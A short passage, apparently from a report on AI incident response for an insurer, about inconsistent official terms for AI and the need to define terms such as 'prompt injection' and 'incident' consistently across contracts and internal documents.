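Official terms can also change. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. US statutes keep the old term, so a search for only one term will miss some of the rules. Many researchers also reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so they would not use it for an insurer's claims agent.

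Gekker and colleagues list shared terminology among the field's priorities. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Until the field agrees on such terms, the insurer should define "prompt injection", "incident" and "customer data" in each contract and use the same definitions in its handbook, system prompts and incident forms.
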